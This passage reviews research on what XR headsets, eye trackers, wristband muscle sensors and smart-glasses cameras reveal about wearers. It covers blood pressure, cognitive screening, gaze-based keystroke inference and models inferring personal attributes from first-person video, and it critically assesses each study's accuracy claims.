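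A task can be designed to reveal traits that ordinary play does not. People rarely stretch out both arms while playing, for example, so a passive observer has little data from which to estimate their wingspan. In one room, players had to pose with their arms outstretched, and the researchers could then estimate wingspan to within 12 centimetres for 98% of them. In another, players had to squat, and those whose heads dropped by less than a quarter of their height were classed as unfit. A small, awkward button showed which hand a player preferred. Players also had to speak their passwords aloud, which gave the researchers a sample of each voice, and where a player looked during one puzzle revealed which languages they knew.

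The researchers also hid most of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) in the game. This is a short test that doctors use to screen for problems with memory, attention and reasoning. For 94% of players, the game score was within two points of the score on the paper version.

Two of the attributes that *Beat Saber* recordings failed to reveal were easy to infer this way. Accuracy rose from 52% to 100% for colour blindness, using a puzzle that people with red-green colour blindness could not solve, and from 55% to 86% for fitness. The comparison is rough because the volunteers and the definitions of fitness were different. Colour blindness was easier to detect because the puzzle tested for it directly, without the need for a sophisticated model, while little in the *Beat Saber* recordings depended on colour vision.

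Some of the other scores are less impressive than they look. The game identified handedness correctly 96% of the time, but 94% of the volunteers were right-handed. The 100% score for disability is based on four disabilities, one physical and three mental. The 98% score for gender relied partly on the players' voices, so it isn't comparable with the 63% from movement alone. College students were overrepresented in the sample, and probably few of them had low cognitive scores for the game to detect. The researchers also did some of the work by hand, such as noting players' spoken passwords.

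The volunteers knew the broad categories of personal information the game would collect, but did not learn the exact attributes until the end. When Nair and colleagues asked them afterwards what the game had been measuring, nobody could name more than three of the attributes. The study shows what a developer could build, but provides no evidence about whether any game on sale does the same.

### Heartbeat and blood pressure

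A headset's motion data contains some health information even when the wearer sits still. Each heartbeat drives blood into the arteries and makes the body recoil very slightly, which shakes the headset resting against the brow and the bridge of the nose. The accelerometers in the Meta Quest and Quest 2 take about 1,000 readings a second, fast enough to record the shape of each pulse.

*BPSniff* (Ye, Mahdad and colleagues, 2025) used these vibrations to estimate blood pressure. The software first splits the accelerometer signal into faster and slower components to separate the pulse from larger movements, such as a turn of the head. A neural network, trained on simultaneous recordings from a headset and an optical pulse sensor, then reconstructs the pattern of blood flow. A second network estimates blood pressure from the shape of successive beats. The method requires no earlier measurement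 of the wearer.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on 37 people with two models of headset, and their work included an eight-week study. The mean error was 1.75 millimetres of mercury for systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) and 1.34 for diastolic pressure, which they describe as comparable to commercial monitors. But an average over 37 people is weak evidence of how accurate the system would be for someone with dangerously high blood pressure, whose reading a doctor or an insurer would most want to know.

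An app can get the necessary data without asking the user for permission. Ye and colleagues collected raw accelerometer readings with a program running in the background, and report that a web page viewed in the headset can also collect them. *When VR Meets BCI* (Ni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which almost 42% of apps in Meta's Quest store collected motion sensor data without declaring a permission request. Most of those apps presumably need the data to work. Another player would find the data much harder to get, because the vibrations are tiny and other people's devices receive poses far less often than 1,000 times a second.

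Ni and colleagues make the much bolder claim that the muscles which widen and narrow the pupil also shake the headset slightly, and that these vibrations correlate with electrical activity in the brain. Their system used accelerometer readings of the vibrations to infer which images people were perceiving, with 52.0% to 67.2% accuracy. They acknowledge that the accelerometer does not measure brain activity directly. The inference relies on several loose correlations, and other teams should reproduce it before anyone treats it as an established risk.

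Measuring a pulse through a headset could be useful to the person wearing it. Ibragimov and colleagues' review of movement privacy lists two papers by Tianfang Zhang and colleagues on reading vital signs from headset motion sensors. The 2022 paper presents this as personal health monitoring, while the 2023 paper presents it as a way to extract sensitive information from people without their noticing.

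### Screening for cognitive decline

The medical case for these inferences is probably best developed for mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that goes beyond normal ageing but leaves a person independent. It often comes before dementia, so doctors want to find it early. A headset can put a patient in a virtual kitchen or grocery shop and record how they cope. The systematic review *Neurotechnological Approaches to Cognitive Rehabilitation in Mild Cognitive Impairment* reports that virtual memory and navigation tasks can detect subtle changes that traditional screening might miss.

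In *Sleep quality metrics combined with virtual reality motion parameters enhance early detection*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 38 patients and 28 healthy people, with an average age of 62, at a hospital in Nanjing. Everyone spent about half an hour in a headset and motion-capture gloves, doing tasks such as matching animals, drawing a clock and touching balls in order. The patients took an average of 451 seconds to complete the ball task, compared with 246 seconds for the healthy group.

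Time on the ball task alone would rank a random patient as more impaired than a random healthy person 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding two sleep questionnaires raised this to 86%, but it fell to 78% when the researchers tested the combined model on people they had left out while fitting it. At its best setting, the combination caught 87% of the patients and cleared 71% of the healthy group. The paper version of the MoCA achieved the same rates in the same 66 people, so the headset has not yet been shown to improve on a cheap test.

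The usefulness of such a result depends on whether a proper examination follows. *Impact of a virtual reality program on the cognitive and psycho-emotional state*, a study of older people with the condition, puts its prevalence at 10.1% among people aged 70 to 74. If Zhang and colleagues' test worked equally well at that age, then among 1,000 people it would flag 88 of the 101 who have the condition and 257 of the 899 who don't. Only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. This is tolerable in a clinic, where flagged people are properly examined and most of the false alarms are caught. A company that bought the same scores would have little reason to pay for the examination.

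An ordinary game may also reveal less. Despite the title of their paper, Zhang and colleagues analysed completion times from tasks they had chosen for the purpose, not the raw stream of movement. *Innovations in dementia screening*, a meta-analysis of virtual reality assessments, found that many systems track movement but that only one study reported what the movement data contributed on its own. One system it covers does rely heavily on 109 measures of motor behaviour, and the meta-analysis describes results from such systems as highly accurate.

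The evidence on autism and attention disorders is thinner. Anjum and Mahmud (2025), in *Beyond the Headset*, describe XR mainly as a treatment for autism, with reports of greater social engagement and less anxiety. They also cover stroke rehabilitation, where movement tracking can support therapy at home. Of the 62 attack papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, the only one on autism measured mental effort in a driving simulator rather than detecting autism. *ADHD diagnostic tools across ages*, a review of how to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, discusses virtual reality with machine learning, but one of its main examples is a system that detects cybersickness, the nausea some people feel in a headset. Researchers have studied stress more, mostly using eye data.

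At least for cognitive decline, a clinical test can also be given covertly. The neurologists in Nanjing gave the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) to people who had agreed to be assessed and would hear the result from a doctor. The escape room's puzzles included most of the same test. Its volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, but people who bought a similarly designed game might never learn that it had tested them.

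## Inferring attention and emotion from eyes and faces

Nair and colleagues could tell from gaze which languages the escape room's players knew because they had designed the puzzle and knew what was in front of each player. Any developer whose app receives gaze data also knows what is in front of the user, since the app decides what to display.

Wearers cannot easily hide what their gaze reveals. Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality*, a survey of research from 2012 to 2022, that people do not fully control their eye movements, which makes gaze a more objective record of behaviour than a questionnaire.

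### From eye images to gaze data

Apple's Vision Pro uses LEDs to project invisible patterns of light onto each eye while infrared cameras film it, according to the company's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025). Software in such systems usually finds the pupil and the reflections of the lights on the front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to the reflections, and the software calculates the gaze direction from that shift. Eyes differ in shape, so the wearer normally calibrates the system first by looking at a few targets in known positions.

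Two tests of the HTC Vive Pro Eye headset, both covered in the 2023 survey, found average gaze-tracking errors of 1.08 and 1.23 degrees, or about four centimetres at a distance of two metres. An app could identify which product on a virtual shelf someone was looking at, but probably not which word on the label.

Software then turns the stream of gaze directions into events by measuring how fast the eye rotates between readings. If the direction barely changes for more than 100 to 200 milliseconds, the software records a fixation, meaning the person is looking at one thing. Between fixations the eye makes rapid jumps called saccades, which typically take 30 to 120 milliseconds according to the VR & AR Wiki. The sequence of fixations and saccades is called a scanpath. In a headset the software must also account for head movement, because someone who keeps looking at a sign while turning their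 head rotates their eyes the other way.

The number of readings an eye tracker takes per second determines which eye movements it can record in detail. A 50-millisecond saccade spans ten readings at 200 per second, but only one or two at 30 per second. Data recorded at the lower rate therefore loses the details of saccades but still shows what a person looked at and for how long.

The same images show how wide the pupil is and when the eyelid covers it, which the software records as a blink. Pupils widen in dim light, but also with mental effort, interest and emotional arousal, so pupil size is hard to interpret without knowing how bright the scene was. A headset could correct for brightness more easily than a camera across a room, because its software controls nearly all the light that reaches the eye.

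### Why the scene matters

A three-second fixation on an advert for short-term loans suggests that the wearer may be worried about money. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain how an app might pick people to target with financial adverts. The app would need to know what the wearer was looking at, because a three-second fixation 12 degrees to the left reveals almost nothing on its own.

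A single long look at an advert is weak evidence of interest, because the advert might have been brighter than its surroundings or hard to read. A developer who controls the scene can rule out such explanations by showing the advert in different places, next to different things, and checking whether the wearer's eyes keep returning to it. Someone who only observes has to wait for a useful comparison to arise by chance.

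### What researchers have inferred from gaze

The evidence from headsets is strongest for identifying people. The *BehaVR* study did this with gaze data from a Quest Pro, but it had only 20 participants. *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from 9,202 people, with about the quality that consumer headsets produce. Its best system wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users while accepting one impostor in 50,000. An attacker using it to search a million people would still get about 20 false matches. The system also needed detailed measurements of both eyes, which an app may not receive.

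*Person Independent, Privacy Preserving, and Real Time Assessment of Cognitive Load* (Bozkir, Geisler and Kasneci, 2019) describes models that recognised high mental workload with more than 80% accuracy, using data from a virtual reality driving experiment that included a dangerous situation. The models used pedal and steering movements as well as pupil data, so the result does not show how well workload can be inferred from the eyes alone.

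The evidence on interests and neurological conditions comes mostly from laboratory studies that used ordinary screens. Rieger and Savin-Williams (2012), in *The Eyes Have It*, showed sexual images to 325 people and found that their pupils tended to widen more for the sex they said they were attracted to. This was an average pattern across groups, which falls well short of a reliable test of one person, and it depended on showing people images chosen for the purpose.

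In *High-throughput classification of clinical populations from natural viewing eye movements*, Tseng and colleagues (2013) recorded people's gaze during 15 minutes of television clips and compared it with a computer model's predictions of which parts of the picture would attract attention. Their classifier separated 14 people with Parkinson's disease from 24 healthy people of similar age with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for labelling everyone healthy. The patients already had a diagnosis, so the study does not show that gaze could reveal the disease before a doctor would notice it.

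Maynard and colleagues list studies that inferred workload, personality, emotion, neurological conditions, preferences and cultural background from fixations, and note that none used an immersive setting. They argue that the findings still apply in headsets because the same attention processes guide the eyes. That is plausible for the general relationships, but the accuracy figures may not hold, because laboratory trackers are often more precise than those in headsets, and volunteers in front of a screen sit still and all see the same pictures.

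### Foveated rendering and access to gaze

Headsets can use eye tracking to reduce rendering work, a purpose unrelated to profiling. People see fine detail only in a central area of their vision about six degrees across. That area covers less than 1% of a view 100 degrees wide and 75 degrees high, so drawing the whole view sharply wastes most of the computation. Foveated rendering draws the area around the gaze point in full detail and the rest more coarsely. This makes it easier to reach about 90 frames a second, which Maynard and colleagues describe as an important threshold for reducing sickness.

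The operating system can do this without telling an app where the wearer is looking. The four main headsets with eye tracking differ in how much they pass on:

| Headset | What apps can receive | Control over access |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | The item a wearer selects, with no continuous gaze data | Apps cannot request gaze; foveated rendering runs without their involvement |
| Meta Quest Pro | Gaze direction in real time | Off by default; the wearer must also approve each app |
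| Varjo XR-4 | Gaze direction, pupil and iris size, how far each eye is open | Permission prompts or system settings |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Coarse or fine eye position and direction, and whether each eye is shut | The wearer approves coarse or fine access |

Apple, as quoted by AppleInsider, says it restricts apps' access to gaze data because what people look at, and for how long, "may reveal our thought process". If a wearer looks at one photograph for ten seconds and then selects another, the app receives the selection but not the earlier gaze.

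Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025) states that the Quest Pro deletes eye images after processing them and never sends them to apps. Approved apps receive what Meta calls "abstracted gaze data", the estimated direction of each eye. This is the data that most of the inferences above require. Meta may process it on its own servers, for example to animate an avatar in a shared app, and crash reports may include a recent sample. Meta's rules restrict how outside developers may use gaze data, but the notice says Meta does not control how their apps use, store or share it.

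Varjo, which makes headsets for professionals, gives developers the most detail. Its documentation, *Eye tracking*, lists smoothed or raw gaze data at 100 or 200 readings a second, but describes the pupil measurements as experimental and does not guarantee their accuracy.

For Android XR, which runs on Samsung's headset, Google's *XR_ANDROID_eye_tracking* (2025) recommends coarse data for simple avatars and fine data for more precise uses. This lets a wearer share less with an app that needs less. However, according to Unity's *Eye tracking and foveated rendering*, an app must request the fine permission to use foveated rendering. A game that uses eye tracking only to run faster must therefore request precise gaze data, and a wearer who refuses may get worse performance.

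Apple has also loosened its restriction somewhat. In visionOS 26.4, it introduced foveated streaming, in which another computer draws the scene and sends the area around the wearer's gaze at higher quality. That computer needs to know roughly where the wearer is looking. UploadVR's *visionOS 26.4 Released With VR Foveated Streaming & Improved Spatial Audio* reports that developers can learn this for the first time. But NVIDIA's *Foveated Streaming Framework* states that its streaming software uses the region only to set picture quality and does not pass it to the app. The two sources conflict on whether apps can get approximate gaze data, but both imply that it now reaches streaming software, which may run on a home computer or in the cloud.

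### Recovering gaze that apps cannot request

Blocking an app's access to gaze data may not prevent it from inferring where the wearer is looking. Foveated rendering makes the graphics processor work harder on whatever the wearer is looking at, and apps can usually measure how quickly the headset draws each frame. Maynard and colleagues found that an app could estimate gaze from such measurements without permission to use the eye tracker.

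They report average errors of 1.1 to 4.4 degrees, but the low end of that range comes from a desktop computer replaying recorded eye movements. On real headsets the errors were larger:

| Setting | Horizontal error | Vertical error |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest Pro | 4.36° | 2.88° |
| Varjo XR-4 | 3.98° | 3.24° |
| Desktop simulation at 200 frames a second | 1.19° | 0.91° |

Fifteen people took part in the Quest Pro test. A horizontal error of 4.36 degrees is about 15 centimetres at two metres, and individual estimates were often much further off. Estimates this accurate could show which of two well-separated posters held someone's attention, but not what they were reading. The method also recorded no pupil data and produced only one estimate a second, far too few to record saccades. Maynard and colleagues describe the errors as comparable to those of ordinary headset eye trackers, which they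 put at two to three degrees. The tests of the Vive Pro Eye suggest that a good tracker is three or four times more accurate than this method was on the Quest Pro.

The researchers did not test the Vision Pro, where the finding would matter most because apps cannot request gaze data. The headset uses foveated rendering and lets apps measure performance, so it seems to meet the conditions for recovering gaze, but the error on this device is unknown. The researchers also did not try to infer any traits from the gaze they recovered.

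In the Quest Pro test, participants reported no significant difference in picture quality or strange objects while the attack was running. The researchers also built two software detectors that look for unusual patterns in the performance measurements. The better one scored 0.99, where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms. It needed about one second of data and no labelled examples of attacks.

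False alarms would be a bigger problem for a commercial detector, because nearly all play would be innocent. Wrongly flagging even 1% of one-second stretches would produce 36 false alarms an hour. Maynard and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could vary the method to avoid detection. Reducing the difference in sharpness between the centre and the edges makes gaze harder to recover. In a trial with one person, cutting this difference to a tenth of the default raised the horizontal error from 2.83 to 9.27 degrees, but such a cut would also lose much of the speed that foveated rendering provides. Adding noise to the gaze data that apps request would not fully solve the problem, because an attacker using this method never requests that data.

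### Reading typed text from an avatar's eyes

An avatar can also reveal a headset wearer's gaze. Vision Pro wearers can type by looking at each key on a virtual keyboard and tapping their fingers together. On video calls, a lifelike avatar, which Apple calls a Persona, replaces the wearer's face and copies their eye movements. Someone who typed during a call therefore showed the other participants which way they looked for each key.

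Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *GAZEploit*, recorded 30 people on Zoom and used a model to estimate gaze from their avatars' eyes, from which they inferred what each person typed. They did not need access to the headset or earlier recordings of the person's typing. Their system detected 96.8% of keystrokes, and 85.9% of its detections were correct. Its five guesses for each key included the right one 92.1% of the time for messages, 86.1% for email and web addresses, 77.0% for passwords and 73.0% for passcodes.

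If errors on different keys were independent, an attacker with that accuracy could not simply read off most passwords. All eight characters of a password would be among the five guesses for each key only about 12% of the time (0.77⁸), and even then up to 390,625 combinations would remain. Messages are more exposed, because ordinary words help an attacker choose between the guesses.

The attack needed an eye tracker, typing by gaze, and an avatar that shows the wearer's eyes to others. In 2024 only the Vision Pro had all three. Apple fixed the problem in visionOS 1.3 by suspending the Persona while the virtual keyboard is active, according to *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability list kept by INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute. The update came out in late July, and Apple added the flaw to its public security notes on 5 September, SecurityWeek reported. The fix protects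 typing, but the avatar's eyes still move at other times so that people can make eye contact. On a call about a shared document, the avatar's eyes might still show roughly which part of the page someone was studying.

### From face tracking to emotion recognition

According to Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025), the Quest Pro analyses images of the wearer's face to estimate its movements and produce a set of generic expressions, such as a smile or a frown. It then deletes the images and uses the expressions to animate the wearer's avatar. The headset might represent a smile as 0.8 for raised lip corners and 0.1 for a lowered brow. Android XR has a separate permission for tracking facial expressions, which Google's *Understand permissions for XR* classes as "dangerous", so an app must ask the wearer for it while running.

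An emotion-recognition model takes eye and face measurements, sometimes with pupil size, voice or heart rate, and outputs a label such as "angry" or a score for how pleasant or intense a feeling is. What it can learn depends on where its training labels come from. A model trained on actors' expressions learns to recognise posed emotion, while one trained on photographs labelled by strangers learns what strangers think a face shows. A model can learn about feelings themselves only if the labels come from the people who had them or from some independent measure, and people do not always describe their own feelings accurately.

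Headset data on emotion is scarce. The 2023 survey of eye-tracked virtual reality lists one emotion recognition dataset with 34 people and another in which 32 people rated their emotions during the experience.

### Whether expressions show feelings

Many emotion-recognition systems assume that anger, fear, happiness and a few other emotions each have a characteristic expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 1,000 studies to test this assumption. It concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for a face to reveal a feeling by itself. Angry adults scowl in only about 30% of cases. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, and the way they express emotions varies between situations and cultures.

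Suppose a wearer is angry for 50 out of 1,000 minutes, and scowls in 30% of the angry minutes and 4% of the rest. That gives 15 angry minutes with scowls and 38 others. A system that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong in about 72% of the minutes with scowls and would miss 35 of the 50 angry minutes. Better sensors cannot fix this, because the errors come from inferring anger from scowls and would occur even if the cameras measured the face perfectly.

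Later evidence mostly supports the sceptics on this point. *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies that recorded both people's emotions and their facial expressions. On average, the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases, or 23% when partial expressions were included.

The best case on the other side is *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen et al., 2021), which used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Certain expressions tended to appear in certain situations, such as weddings or sporting events, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But the researchers did not know what the people in the videos felt, and they trained the network that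 classified expressions on the judgements of English speakers in India.

These findings are compatible, because an expression can be linked to a situation across millions of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at a given moment. A headset could perhaps do better than a photograph, because an app can use data on what has just happened in the scene and learn how a particular wearer's face usually moves. To show this, researchers would have to compare the headset's predictions with wearers' own reports over weeks of ordinary use. A wrong label can do harm if an employer or teacher believes it, which is one reason European law restricts emotion recognition at work and in schools.

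### Muscle signals at the wrist

The Meta Ray-Ban Display comes with a wristband that measures muscle activity. To move a finger, the brain sends signals along nerves to muscles in the forearm, which produce small voltages as they contract. Electrodes in the band detect these voltages through the skin, a technique called surface electromyography, and a model uses them to identify gestures such as a pinch. The band detects signals that have reached the muscles, so it cannot read thoughts, though it may register movements too slight for an onlooker to see.

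In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, Meta's research group CTRL-labs (2025) trained such models on data from thousands of people. The models worked for new users without individual calibration, and people could write with finger movements at 20.9 words a minute. Anyone with the raw signal and a similar model could therefore recover private messages written this way, but an app that received only the word "pinch" could not.

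The raw signal probably also helps to identify people. Adapting the handwriting model to one person made it more accurate, which suggests that individuals' signals differ in consistent ways. *Multi-day dataset of forearm and wrist electromyogram* (Pradhan, He and Jiang, 2022) provides recordings of 43 people on three different days for research on biometric identification as well as gestures. It is unclear how well identification would work among thousands of people wearing a consumer band.

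Health inferences are more speculative. Doctors use electromyography to investigate nerve and muscle disorders, and a tremor is a pattern of muscle activity, so a band worn all day might pick up something useful. But a clinical test uses carefully placed electrodes and set tasks, while a consumer band may shift on the wrist as the wearer cooks or drives. Ibragimov and colleagues' count of attack papers has no category for muscle sensors, and research on what an attacker could learn from them has barely begun.

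### What people say they would accept

People's objections depend heavily on what someone does with an inference. Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, surveyed 504 people in the United States and 511 in Germany about 11 things eye tracking might reveal, including stress, depression, sexual preference and identity. They asked how comfortable people would be if an assistant app on their glasses or phone inferred these things. For most of the 11, average comfort rarely reached the neutral point of the scale.

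Respondents were consistently more comfortable when the inference helped them. In one version of the question, an assistant detected a possible heart condition and suggested seeing a doctor, while in another it reported the condition to the person's insurer and employer. People also minded more when friends, colleagues, company employees or the public could see the data than when it stayed on the device. Sending it to the app's cloud service made no significant difference, except for inferences about sexual preference. This trust may be misplaced, since a company's employees can sometimes see what is on its servers.

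Whether the device was a pair of glasses or a phone made no detectable difference. But few respondents had ever owned augmented reality glasses, so most were imagining the experience. The questions also referred to data collected by the device in general, so the answers are better evidence of how people feel about the inferences than about eye tracking.

Germans were less comfortable than Americans with most of the inferences, especially those about heart conditions, depression, gender and body mass index. The American sample was more representative, matching the population by age, sex and ethnicity. The Americans were 44 on average and the Germans 30. Age is unlikely to explain the difference in comfort, because the researchers controlled for it and older respondents were more worried about several of the inferences, including heart conditions and depression.

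## What AI learns from first-person video

Gaze data reveals little without a record of what was in front of the wearer. The camera on smart glasses records this directly, because it points wherever the wearer's head does. It also films other people, but much of the footage concerns the wearer, showing, for example, the letters on their kitchen table or the street where they live.

### From a question to an answer

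Suppose someone in a restaurant asks their glasses to translate a menu. The wake phrase activates the assistant, and the camera takes a photograph. The glasses send the photograph and the spoken question to an app on the wearer's phone, which forwards them to a server. On the server, a multimodal model divides the picture into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes these together with the question. It generates an answer a fragment at a time, and the glasses read it aloud. The phone or the glasses may handle simpler requests without the server.

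The server may keep a copy of the exchange. An assistant with memory also saves some of it, perhaps as a note that the wearer avoids shellfish. The photograph usually contains more than the question required. A photograph of a menu might also show a bank card or a companion's wedding ring, and anyone who has the photograph can ask a model about those.

Wearers of Meta's glasses sometimes take pictures by accident. An update to Meta AI, the glasses' assistant, allows an ordinary question such as "what kind of plant is this?" to trigger the camera. UploadVR points out that this made accidental photographs much more likely, because the glasses sometimes mistakenly detect "Hey Meta" when nobody said it. In the United States and Canada, the Live AI feature lets wearers continue a conversation without repeating the wake phrase, and an accidental capture can then include video.

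### Continuous watching

Smart glasses normally take one photograph per question, at a moment the wearer chooses. In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that takes in images and sound throughout a session. They combined Meta's Ray-Ban glasses with Gemini Live, a Google service that accepts streamed sound and pictures, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can browse the web, send email and manage files.

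The glasses send 24 frames a second to a phone app. The app keeps about one frame a second, compresses it, and sends it to Gemini along with the sound. If the wearer says "add this to my Amazon cart", Gemini identifies the product in view and writes an instruction for OpenClaw, which runs on the wearer's own computer or a rented server. OpenClaw finds the product, puts it in the cart, and sends the result back to Gemini, which relays it to the wearer.

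Four of the researchers used the system in their daily lives in February and March 2026. They made 555 requests over 25.8 hours, and 39% of the requests (about 216) used the camera. At one frame a second, 25.8 hours comes to about 93,000 frames, or more than 400 for each camera request. The actual number of frames was probably lower because users could switch to sound alone, but continuous watching still sends far more footage to a server than is needed to answer the wearer's questions.

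The extra footage also makes the system useful. After a casual conversation, one user realised it was worth keeping and said "save this conversation to memory". Another asked about a printed paper that had already moved out of view, and the system answered from earlier frames. The users built up logs of meals, purchases and places, and could ask what they had eaten that week or when they had last visited a street. One added years of records from Google, Facebook and other services. Anyone who gained access to such a memory could read about the owner's habits directly, without having to infer them.

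Liu and colleagues found privacy less of a concern for wearers than they had expected, reasoning that users kept control of their data. Users do control the saved memories, which are stored on a machine they choose, but every frame also goes to Google. The researchers were more concerned about bystanders, who might reasonably fear that a stranger's AI was identifying them and looking them up. They kept the trial within their own team partly because continuous recording raised serious privacy problems.

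Video at one frame a second and reduced quality limits what a model can make out. In a separate laboratory test with 12 people, the system completed only 58% of note-taking tasks correctly, mainly because it misread small print on receipts.

Meta may also be moving towards longer recording. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes reports that the company is testing a "super-sensing" prototype. According to SiliconANGLE, people inside Meta disagree about whether to train AI on the data the prototype would collect. Meta told the Financial Times that it does not comment on internal prototypes.

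### What the camera reveals about the person wearing it

A head-mounted camera almost never films its wearer's face. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this protects the wearer's privacy, using 5,625 clips of about 800 people doing skilled activities in 131 places and another 4,000 clips of 112 people at home. Each clip came with video of the same events from a camera elsewhere in the room.

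The researchers tested three kinds of private information. Demographic information covered the wearer's gender, race and age group, and situational information covered where or when the clip was recorded. Individual information meant the wearer's identity, which the researchers tested by having a model find other videos of the same person. The demographic labels came largely from paid workers who watched the third-person videos, so the models were predicting how a stranger would describe the wearer.

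The study also varied what the attacker had to work with. The weakest attacker used a general model without any further training. A stronger one first trained the model on labelled videos of the same kind. These are the best scores for each:

| Task | Simple guessing | Without further training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.7% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Race (three groups) | 54.2% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
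| Age (three groups) | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| Find another first-person video of the wearer | 0.6% | 4.9% | 81.3% |
| Find a third-person video of the wearer | 0.6% | 7.3% | 50.3% |
| Find another video of the same place | Not reported | 28.6% | 89.2% |
| Find the same moment from another camera | 0.1% | 2.0% | 15.4% |

For the first three rows, simple guessing means always choosing the most common group, and for the others it means picking a video at random. According to the paper's abstract, untrained models recovered identity, scene, gender and race with 70–80% accuracy, but the results support this only for gender. Accuracy was 65% for race and far lower for identity and scene.

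The age score is high only because most of the people belonged to one age group. When Li and colleagues tested the same model on the clips filmed at home, its accuracy for age fell from 79.6% to 32.9%, about the same as random guessing among three groups. Its accuracy for gender held up much better, at 73.7%.

Training made the biggest difference to matching. A company with plenty of labelled footage could therefore link videos that a casual user of a general model could not. But the 0.6% chance level implies about 175 candidates, so the 81.3% score does not show how well the method would work among millions of people.

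It is also unclear how much of that matching relied on the person rather than the surroundings. Some recordings contained several attempts at one activity, so two clips of the same wearer might show the same room on the same day. The model trained on the first collection still matched 72.5% of the clips filmed at home, but participants filmed those in their own homes, so the model could have matched them by something like a sofa. The distinction may not matter much to a wearer, since a stranger could link the videos either way.

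### Hands, rooms and routes

Li and colleagues found that the wearer's hands were among the parts of the picture that most affected one model's predictions. Hands show skin colour and signs of age, and sometimes rings or nail varnish. However, a program given only the hands was right about gender 45.3% of the time, worse than a coin toss. It may have been trained on a different kind of photograph, or the models that did better may have combined hands with other clues, such as sleeves.

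The picture also moves with the wearer's head. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments that identified camera wearers from this movement, so first-person video contains a rough version of the motion data that headsets record. Their own models generally did better when they could use the order of the frames, as would be expected if movement helped.

Someone could identify a person from the rooms and streets in a video, without measuring the body. In the place-matching test, the model found other videos of the same location, not its address. An attacker would still need a reference video of that place, perhaps from a property listing or the wearer's social media.

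A video of a route can identify the wearer even when no single place on it would. Suppose a clip begins at someone's front door and ends at their desk, in a city of a million people. If 500 people live on the street, 2,000 work in the building, and where people live is unrelated to where they work, then on average only one person would match both places by chance (1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.002). The wearer could therefore be the only person in the city who fits.

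Third-person video can show what the wearer's camera misses. Li and colleagues describe a student who posts first-person videos online while someone else has access to the school's surveillance cameras. Their attack compares the student's clip with the surveillance footage, picks the few most similar recordings, predicts the person's gender or race from each, and combines those predictions with the one from the original clip. This raised the best score for gender without additional training from 73.2% to 79.5%. One weaker model improved from 63.9% to 79.0%.

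The attack can reveal the wearer's gender even when it picks the wrong person. The best match was the actual wearer only half the time, but was someone of the same gender 82% of the time. The attacker needs a matching system trained on paired videos, so somebody with only a general model could not carry out the attack.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew that several first-person videos came from one person, as would be obvious if they appeared on the same account. Combining predictions across the videos raised the best score without training for gender to 77.0%, but the best scores for race and age fell slightly. The researchers had expected all three to rise, but combining videos cannot correct a mistake that a model makes in every one.

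### Inferences from everyday videos

*EgoPrivacy* covers appearance, identity and place. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also infer facts about a person's life. They collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had posted on social media, and asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba for each creator's gender, age, education, marital status, income, location and occupation. Sixty volunteers answered the same questions about ten videos each.

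Only 23% of the videos were first-person, and people were visible in most of the collection. The results are therefore better evidence about personal videos in general than about smart glasses.

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as superhuman, but the accuracy figures leave out the models' "unknown" answers. When GPT-4o mini, the best model on occupation, gave an answer, it was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 29.9% for people. It named an occupation for only 3.5% of its inputs, so it gave a correct answer for fewer than 3% of them. The volunteers could also answer "unknown" but almost never did, except on location.

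The results are less dramatic when every video is counted, including those a model declined to answer. Qwen-VL-Max, the study's default model, was right about gender in 79% of its answers on full videos, but it declined to answer for a quarter of them, so it was correct for about 59% of all videos. People were correct for 67%. By this measure, Qwen-VL-Max beat people only on location. Another model, Qwen-VL-Plus, was slightly better than people on education, income and occupation and worse on the rest.

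An attacker might still prefer the cautious model. Someone searching a million videos for targets does not need an answer for each one, and a model that picks out the easy cases would provide a long list with fewer mistakes. The risk to a wearer therefore varies greatly between videos, because most may reveal nothing about the person's job while one filmed at work reveals it immediately.

The models' reasoning was often close to stereotype. One model inferred that a video's creator was a young, single, female student, partly from slow, low shots of stone railings and reflections in water. It took the absence of companions as evidence that the creator was single. The evidence was much better in another case, where a model inferred that the creator was an engineer because the video examined a shopping mall's air-conditioning system.

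A model's explanation may also be wrong about what led to its answer. Zhang and colleagues hid objects that the models had cited as evidence and ran the inference again. They found that some common objects, especially mobile phones, had made the answers less accurate. A wearer who asked why an assistant inferred that they had a low income could therefore get a plausible but false reason, and might hide the wrong things in future.

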